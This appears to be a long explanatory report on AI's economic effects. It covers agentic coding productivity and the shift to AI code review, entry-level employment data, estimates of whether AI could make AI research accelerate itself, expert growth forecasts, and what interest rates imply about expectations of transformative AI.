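Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work because AI tends to write longer code than people do. But the effect also shrinks sharply from pull requests to releases, and code length matters much less for those measures.

Demirer and colleagues then looked for an effect on users. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a larger share of apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them. The data can't separate these explanations, and they don't cover the software that companies write for their own use, where AI's benefits could be larger.

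Other estimates of AI's effect on programming vary widely. Demirer and colleagues cite field experiments in which early autocomplete tools raised output by about 26%, and a randomised trial in which agents made experienced developers 19% less productive. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written code in more than 30 million commits. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the US, but that this has increased programmers' code contributions by only 3.6%. The 3.6% appears to be an average that includes people who barely use AI, while Demirer and colleagues follow people who chose to adopt it. Some may have adopted an agent because they were about to start a large project, which would make the agent look more effective than it is. Matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

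### How easily AI output replaces human effort

The shrinking gains give a rare direct estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with new effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, the next stage's output is multiplied by

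(θ × A^r + 1 − θ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the earlier stage's output and the new effort. θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises if it receives 1% more from the stage before. With θ at 0.5, the formula gives:

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain at the next stage from four times the code | From unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 26% |
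| 0.5 | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | No limit |
| 2 | 125% | No limit |

Demirer and colleagues find that an elasticity of 0.25 fits their data. At that value, a fourfold increase in code brings nearly all the benefit that unlimited code could. The stage at which AI enters the chain matters far more. In this example, unlimited code two stages before release would raise releases by 10%, while a tool that improved output by 30% one stage before release would raise them by 11%.

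The estimate assumes that people's effort at later stages stays fixed. If developers used the time they saved on writing code to review more of it, some of the rise in releases came from that extra effort, and the true elasticity is even lower. The elasticity could also be higher than estimated, because code is released some time after it is written. Agents that work alone became widely available only in 2025, so some of their code may not have reached users yet.

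The capital-labour estimates that Jones and Tonetti rely on, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, are based on older machines. A common method is to measure how much more equipment firms use per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of equipment. This shows how firms choose among the machines available at the time. A mill could not replace its bookkeeper with looms, however cheap they became. AI keeps expanding the work machines can do, so replacing people with machines may become easier even if relative prices stay the same.

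Demirer and colleagues' estimate has the advantage of being based on AI itself, but it has a similar limit. It applies to a production chain in which people still do most of the final steps, and firms can change that division of work.

### When AI also does the checking

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Afterward, AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

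The company coped mainly by having people review less of the code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because volume also rose, roughly nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. Among those that people did review, AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments and took 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance than comparable human-written ones.

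The company accepted AI-written changes as often as others, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about mistakes that nobody noticed. A reviewer can miss many mistakes, as the AI judge of freelance projects did. Even if it approved every GPT-5.5 project that human experts passed, the experts would have rejected about two-thirds of the projects it approved. Automatic tests catch many mistakes in software, but not, for example, a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted.

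AI review is a simple case of agents working together, and most tests leave out such collaboration. A firm's output depends on people dividing up work, passing it on and correcting each other. AI's effect on the economy may likewise depend on whether large groups of agents can coordinate, which can't be tested by giving one agent one assignment at a time. In the latest freelance results, a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improved the results.

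Scores for single agents could therefore understate what AI can do if agents are good at catching each other's mistakes, or overstate it if agents share the same blind spots or an early misunderstanding spreads through all the others' work. Either effect could be much larger in a group of a thousand agents than in a pair.

### Fewer first jobs

If AI were replacing many people, this should eventually appear in employment records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which handles payrolls for other firms. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with.

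The sample shows no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. This is not surprising given how little work is done with AI. Surveys found that nearly half of American workers used generative AI by 2025, but the Anthropic Institute's simulations put the share of all work done with AI at 1.4% in mid-2026.

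Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young people in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Firms are hiring fewer newcomers, while people already in those jobs are leaving or losing them less often than before.

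The loss is also small compared with total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall among those workers amounts to about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same occupations grew by about 10%.

The strongest sign that AI is involved comes from records of how people use Claude. Anthropic separates conversations in which Claude does a task for the user from those in which it helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude is often used to do the task, but not in those where it is often used to help. Among workers over 40, employment is slightly higher in occupations where Claude is often used to help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books, which is most of what a new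 graduate has to offer, and complements knowledge gained from experience.

Pay has hardly changed in the payroll data, but the data contain only base salaries, so cuts in bonuses or shares would not appear. In the Anthropic Institute's simulation, displaced office workers can lose either pay or jobs, depending on how fast wages adjust. So far, young workers seem to be losing jobs rather than pay.

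### Remote work and other explanations

AI is not the only change that could have hurt young office workers since 2022. Interest rates rose, the pandemic disrupted education, and many firms kept remote work, which may make it harder to train inexperienced staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records going back to 2018, and then adjusted for other differences between occupations:

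| Adjustment | Employment growth in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data. But Lambert and Schindler, who supplied the table's measure of remote work, found in their own 2026 study that the link between AI exposure and employment becomes much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll records and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and classified people by seniority instead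 of age. Payroll records are a better guide to who has a job, although ADP's clients are not typical of all firms.

Education is the more serious problem. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the 8 points that remain after all three adjustments could be due to chance. Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates are struggling. If AI is replacing what they learned at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, but if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment is necessary.

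The timing is also inconclusive. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other studies found similar falls in the hiring of young exposed workers in the US and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so something else probably started the decline. But the decline was more than a return to normal after the pandemic, when exposed occupations had grown faster than others. They were back at their earlier relative level by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years.

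The 19% probably also overstates the national gap, because the payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the relative fall was only 2.2 points, and the true value could have been zero. AI is probably reducing hiring of young workers in some occupations, but how much of the national decline it has caused is still unknown.

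### From part of the work to nearly all of it

All this evidence comes from firms where people still do most of the work. For such firms, it supports the weak-link argument that large gains on one task lead to much smaller gains in finished products. It also suggests that firms react to partial automation by hiring fewer beginners and checking less, well before they dismiss experienced staff.

In Demirer and colleagues' model, the gain from unlimited code is small only because people still have to put effort into later stages. If AI did every stage, including deciding what to publish, more computing power would produce more software without more human effort. The main limit might then be finding users.

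The employment figures are also hard to extrapolate to human-level AI. Young people who could not get an office job in 2025 could still look for work in occupations less exposed to AI, where employment was growing. If machines could also do those jobs, displaced workers would have far fewer alternatives. Pay could also hold steady or rise while little work is automated and then collapse later, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

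Progress from partial to near-complete automation may also be uneven. Agents fail many freelance projects because they cannot yet operate professional software well, so one improvement in that skill could let them pass dozens of projects at once. But if most of the remaining failures have different causes, scores will rise more slowly as the easy projects run out.

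## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Researchers can now roughly test whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it could if each one-point rise in AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that recent models have raised productivity by about 9% per point. Both figures are based on little data, and the 9% figure is probably rising.

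### Where the 15% comes from

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Their condition, again, is that the two research loops, one through past discoveries and one through help from AI, add up to more than 1. If the first loop contributes 0.4, the second has to supply more than 0.6, so the second divided by 0.6 has to exceed 1. That ratio is the product of three quantities along the second loop:

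return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve if research effort rises by 1%. The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and chips, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1.

The third quantity comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. On average, 2.7 times as much training compute adds 6.5 points to the index, and the calculation assumes that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient would add as many. The product is 1 × gain per point × 6.5, which exceeds 1 if the gain per point is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

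Raising capability by one point requires algorithms that are about 17% better (15% in logarithms, which the paper uses). With a return of 1, research effort must then also rise by 17% for algorithms to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If the extra point of capability increases research effort by more than that, progress speeds up.

### Where the 9% comes from

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, whereas reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain.

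The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% per point. Faster engineers speed up only part of the research, because experiments also need chips. In one study, researchers' pay was around a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

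But 9% is an average, and the later points have probably added more than the earlier ones. If the first eight points added 2% each, the last eight must have added about 15% each to reach the same fourfold gain, and the loop would already be at the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed (in logarithms) |
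|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and covers every stage of model development. If it is right, a gain of 9% per point is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. A gain of 3% is too small in every row. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, to 23% per point if inputs grew fivefold a year and algorithms threefold.

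Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain per point without asking people how productive they feel. An older study implies that one extra point is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies of the same AI. Multiplying this figure by the share of the research budget that pays for running AI researchers gives the gain. At 35%, that share would have to be about half to reach the threshold, and at 16%, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No laboratory publishes the share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If it started at 0.1%, it had reached 10%, and another fivefold rise would bring it to half.

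### Adding the money

If each point of capability speeds up AI research by 9%, the research loop provides a little under 0.6 of the total feedback of 1 that acceleration requires. Economic feedback would have to provide the rest, by paying for compute to train larger models and to speed up research on algorithms. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, and spending rises in step with revenue, each point of capability would need to raise revenue by only about 4% to provide the missing 0.4.

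The economy as a whole is far below that. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, they expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. Even if capability rose by only 16 points in that time, the gain in output would be 0.05% per point.

A single AI company can easily increase its revenue by 4% per point of capability. If its revenue triples while capability rises by 16 points, revenue grows by 7% per point. Some of that growth would have happened without the rise in capability, as more customers heard of the product, but individual companies may well be reaching 4% already. They can't all do so for long, because they compete for the same limited supply of chips.

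*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of feedback in a model of the whole economy. In their summary, Davidson and colleagues report that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, and that 8% is enough to double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have historically diminished much more slowly than returns to research in other fields. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

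These low thresholds depend on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which means a shortage of human work on some tasks never holds back the others. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and when they include them, each additional AI worker helps less and growth keeps accelerating only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The 13% figure is therefore a poor guide to when explosive growth would begin. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach very high growth.

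Progress could also accelerate through hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds that each of three feedback loops alone would sustain an acceleration: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. Chip production has the highest odds but is the slowest loop, because it requires building factories.

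### Harder ideas

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that industries from farming to semiconductors need ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI software may not follow this pattern. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of the return to software research: 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models, with an uncertainty range of 1.07 to 3.21 for the last.

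If AI did all the research, a return above 1 would be enough for progress to accelerate, because more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run proportionally more researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that with returns of 1.2 to 1.9, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it down.

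However, the estimates probably overstate how much research staff contribute. Laboratories' compute grew along with their headcount, so some of the progress credited to additional researchers came from additional chips. A thousand new AI researchers who had to share the existing chips would achieve less than the estimated returns suggest.

### Compute for experiments

How much AI speeds up AI research depends partly on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. Current research relies heavily on chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other training, and only about 10% for the final training of its models.

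Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily laboratories replace compute with staff when the relative price of the two changes. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. How easily staff can replace compute depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say that if they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

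If compute is hard to replace, it severely limits how much AI researchers can speed up research. With equal weights for staff and experimental compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, unlimited AI researchers would only double research output, however capable they were.

Compute may also be necessary to get the full benefit of better algorithms. In a separate 2025 paper on the origin of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without later improvements. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If AI researchers found many more improvements of this kind while training compute stayed fixed, much of the benefit would not appear until more chips were available.

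Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but checking an answer in biology may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks. This is another reason AI could speed up research on algorithms long before it speeds up progress at most jobs.

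### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, collect several of them. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

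To get the second figure, Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published only totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

Neither figure measures how much faster research became. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that the speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall output. Suppose AI does 26% of the work in unlimited amounts, and people put all their effort into the other 74% without its help. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, research output could rise at most 2.2-fold, and with an elasticity of 0.3, at most 1.5-fold. If AI did 80% of the work, the limits would be 62-fold and tenfold. The gain from automating the first quarter of the work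 is therefore a poor guide to the gain from automating the last quarter.

The remaining work may be hard to hand over to AI. Recent models generally outperform people who are given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better. But the models often fail at complicated debugging, and OpenAI's tests include research bugs that experienced researchers can resolve, given hours or days, but GPT-6 cannot. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of Anthropic staff, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This is progress in judgement, where many people expected humans to stay ahead the longest, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

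Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's paper, from late October 2026, puts the research loop closer to the threshold than Cunningham and colleagues do. It separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of a chip on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The usual model assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. Tadepalli objects that, under this assumption, enough first-year students could outperform the researcher who led OpenAI's original GPT models.

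In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow. The returns to research on efficiency and on capability must each exceed 1.

For efficiency, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff, which Tadepalli puts at 0.86 a year in logarithms, or 2.4-fold. Four estimates of efficiency growth give very different answers:

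| What became more efficient | Yearly gain | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models, at a fixed science score | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

Tadepalli combines them into a central estimate of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The central estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45, and comes from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Tadepalli assumes that long tasks become rarer in a regular pattern, so that each doubling of the length AI can manage automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

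When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of draws. That figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the published estimates. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

Anthropic's index offers a rough check on the capability estimate and does not match it well. At the pace Tadepalli assumes, the share of research that needs people would have fallen by about 65% between March and August 2026. In Anthropic's figures, it fell by 25%, from 99% to 74%. Using that slower pace in Tadepalli's formula lowers the capability return from 3.45 to just under 1. The index covers only five months at one company, and staff may not yet give AI all the work it could do. Still, it casts doubt on the finding that capability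 is improving easily fast enough.

The model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both returns exceeded 1. But its results could be too conservative, because in it AI never automates all research, and better-than-human research judgement counts only as extra efficiency.

### Very fast progress without a runaway

Ord argues that models that include only efficiency gains give something like a lower bound on what AI research could achieve. AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent instead of cheaper to run whenever that helped more, and presumably they would.

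How fast AI could improve depends partly on the *generation time*, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. In a sequence Ord finds plausible, AI takes over more of the research and the generation time shrinks, so the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, growth continues at a steady rate, much faster than when people did the research, until AI approaches some ceiling.

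Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of models took three months, each would have to be about 16 times as efficient as the last for algorithms to improve at ten times today's pace. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model without retraining it from the beginning, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

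Whether growth would in theory reach infinity hardly matters for the economy. If AI research ran ten times as fast for just two years, it could produce two decades of progress. The supply of chips and the speed of adoption would still limit what firms did with that progress afterward.

### How long the assumption could hold

A model without strong intelligence feedback probably describes 2026 fairly well, and may do so for another year or two. The 9% figure is more likely too high than too low as an average for the past, and a shortage of compute for experiments would keep the feedback weak for longer. But AI's share of research work is rising quickly, and Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI automates research projects that take people months. Any forecast that reaches into the 2030s should include weak feedback as one of several scenarios.

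The most direct test would be a trial inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial among the data they most want. The company could give some research teams its newest model and others a model five points weaker, with every team getting the same number of staff and chips. If the teams with the newer model made more than about 2.2 times as much progress as the others, the gain per point would exceed the 15% threshold. Comparing models only one point apart would be much harder, because research output already varies by more than 15% between teams.

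Without such a trial, outsiders can track how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If that amount began to fall much faster than threefold a year, while spending on research staff and chips grew no faster than before, AI would be the most likely explanation. Outsiders could notice the change late, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. They would also need companies to publish how much compute they use for training, which companies have mostly stopped doing since 2024.

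## Forecasts, bets and market prices

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects combine a prediction of how capable AI will become with a prediction of how the economy would respond. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking people to predict growth at three stated levels of AI capability. Their survey therefore addresses the economic question more directly than most forecasts do.

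### What experts expect if AI becomes that capable

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average. The economists gave these answers:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
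| What AI can do by 2030 | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Almost all such jobs that take five days | Better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks |
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| US growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today, so the rapid scenario is close to human-level AI that costs about as much as human workers. Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expects growth of 2.5%, barely above the recent average of 2.4%.

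The economists also predicted labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It stood at 62.6% in January 2025. They expect 61.5% in early 2030 in the slow scenario and 59.3% in the rapid one. Further ahead, the four groups give fairly similar forecasts for the rapid scenario:

| Median forecast, rapid scenario | Growth a year, 2045–49 | Low and high forecasts (10th and 90th percentiles) | Participation in 2050 |
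|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0% and 7.0% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 5.3% | 2.3% and 9.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0% and 7.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 4.5% | 2.5% and 7.1% | 57.7% |

These growth rates are far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's baseline and closer to the 4.3% in Hanson's case where machine labour never gets cheaper. But machine labour would probably be much cheaper by the late 2040s, so the economists must expect something else to hold growth back for 15 years or more. They most often cited slow adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

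Karger and colleagues asked about growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49, but not in the years between, when a boom would be most likely. The first period ends before AI has to reach the rapid scenario's level, and the second begins about 15 years later. If growth were 10% a year from 2031 to 2040 instead of about 3.4%, the economy would end up almost twice as large as it otherwise would, yet growth in 2045–49 could still be 3.5%.

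The sample may also be unusual, since only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth because the survey displayed it prominently. The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. Their combined answers imply about a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

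### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults about AI itself instead of growth. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long displaced workers would need to find a job. The researchers then ran their simulation with the median answers, and the result was close to their "substantial" scenario, in which AI raises GDP by about 8% by 2030.

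An extra 8% over five years is about 1.6 percentage points of growth a year. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.4%, the same as the recent average. The two surveys used different samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people don't connect their expectations for AI with their expectations for GDP. Alternatively, the simulation may overestimate how much AI raises growth. It also combines median answers to separate questions, and perhaps no single respondent held that combination of views.

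### Why forecasts differ so widely

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects predictions from economists, banks and people in the AI industry. Among them are two from 2023, when Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek predicted 2.8 points. Forecasts for the next decade range much more widely, from 0.1 to 30 extra points a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). After ten years, the economy would be 1% larger than without AI under the lowest forecast and about 13 times as large under the highest.

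Company heads tend to expect more disruption than economists do. Amodei has suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, whereas the median economist in the 2026 survey expects 6% in 2030 even in the rapid scenario.

Cunningham concluded that the disagreement over growth "is about the AI, not about the economics", because people who expect slow growth doubt that AI will become very capable. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into its sources. About 79% comes from each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario, 16% from disagreement about what would happen in the same scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how capable AI will become.

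That last figure is small partly because these economists expect capability to make little difference to growth. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter give it less than 7%. If the rapid scenario adds one point to growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If someone thinks human-level AI would add 20 points, the same gap would change their forecast by 2.6 points. So Cunningham could be right about the people at the extremes, and Karger and colleagues could be right about the economists they surveyed. Respondents may also have imagined different levels of AI under the same label, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge.

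The survey shows that economists can accept rapid AI progress and still predict moderate growth, which fits the weak-link explanation in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

### The argument from interest rates

Bond prices also reflect a forecast, and investors have far more money at stake in it than people answering a survey do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that if investors expected transformative AI, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases people lend less, so interest rates rise.

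In the simplest models,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth in consumption

where θ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, consumption growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 5% gives 6%, and growth of 30%, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, gives 31%.

To test the link between real interest rates and growth, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which measure real rates directly. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The data cover only a few decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily and amount to few independent observations. They found the same link using changes in surveyed growth expectations, unexpected news about patents, and forecasts of inflation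 in 89 countries. All of this evidence comes from ordinary variations in growth, so it can't show how investors would react to the prospect of 30% growth.

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

But rates rise much less if transformative AI is merely possible. Suppose there is a chance p that it arrives before a bond matures, and that money is then worthless to the bondholder, who is either fabulously rich or dead. The bond is worth only 1 − p of its usual price, and over T years this raises its yearly yield by −ln(1 − p)/T. If money keeps some value, the yield rises by less. Other things being equal, the largest possible increases are therefore:

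| Chance of transformative AI before the bond matures | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Low rates in 2023 were thus good evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was nearly certain within 30 years, but poor evidence against a one-in-five chance, because many other things can move rates by 0.7 points. A later rise would also be hard to interpret, because AI companies and their suppliers now borrow heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up whether or not lenders expect explosive growth.

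### Objections to reading rates this way

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar matters less to people in the future if growth means more of the same goods, but it may matter more if growth brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for a fatal disease. People would then want to save for them.

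The distribution of income also affects interest rates, which rise in one of the economist Caleb Maresca's models and fall in another. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households get a share of AI's labour based on their wealth when it is invented. Under that assumption, interest rates rise substantially before AI arrives. In his 2026 model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. This could happen if people who might lose their wages to AI were willing to accept a low return in exchange for safety.

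In the 2026 model, chips would still be expensive to finance despite low bond yields. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, so a company raising money for a risky data centre would have to offer about 20% a year. That is closer to the right interest rate for Hanson's investment rule than the near-zero rate on safe bonds is.

Share prices are also hard to interpret. In a standard formula, a share's price is next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate of dividends. If AI raises both rates by ten percentage points, the price does not change. Chow and colleagues add that fear of a disaster would lower share prices while hope of a boom might raise them, so the two could cancel out.

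### The economy that was due to take off around 2025

Hanson defended his model's 18-month doubling time by citing his own 1998 projection, which extrapolated from the history of world growth. Its median forecast was that around 2025 the economy would shift to doubling every one to two years, or growing by 41% to 100% a year. No such acceleration has happened. US output grew by 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, a rate that would double it in 29 years.

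How much this counts against the projection depends on the projection's uncertainty, which Hanson called large. A median forecast leaves a 50% chance that the change comes later. Suppose someone initially gave the projection a 50% chance of being sound, and expected no such change this century if it was unsound. After seeing no change by the median date, they should lower the chance that it was sound to one third. Each further year of normal growth would lower it again.

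The missed forecast is even weaker evidence against the growth model, because the model doesn't predict when machines will be able to replace people at a profit. It describes what happens once they can, and in 2025 machines could not yet do most jobs.

Hanson mentioned a second forecast for the same year, that cheap computers would match the power of a human brain. This one roughly came true, if Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the brain is right. Machines that could replace most workers did not arrive with the hardware, which is evidence against the view that only hardware was missing.

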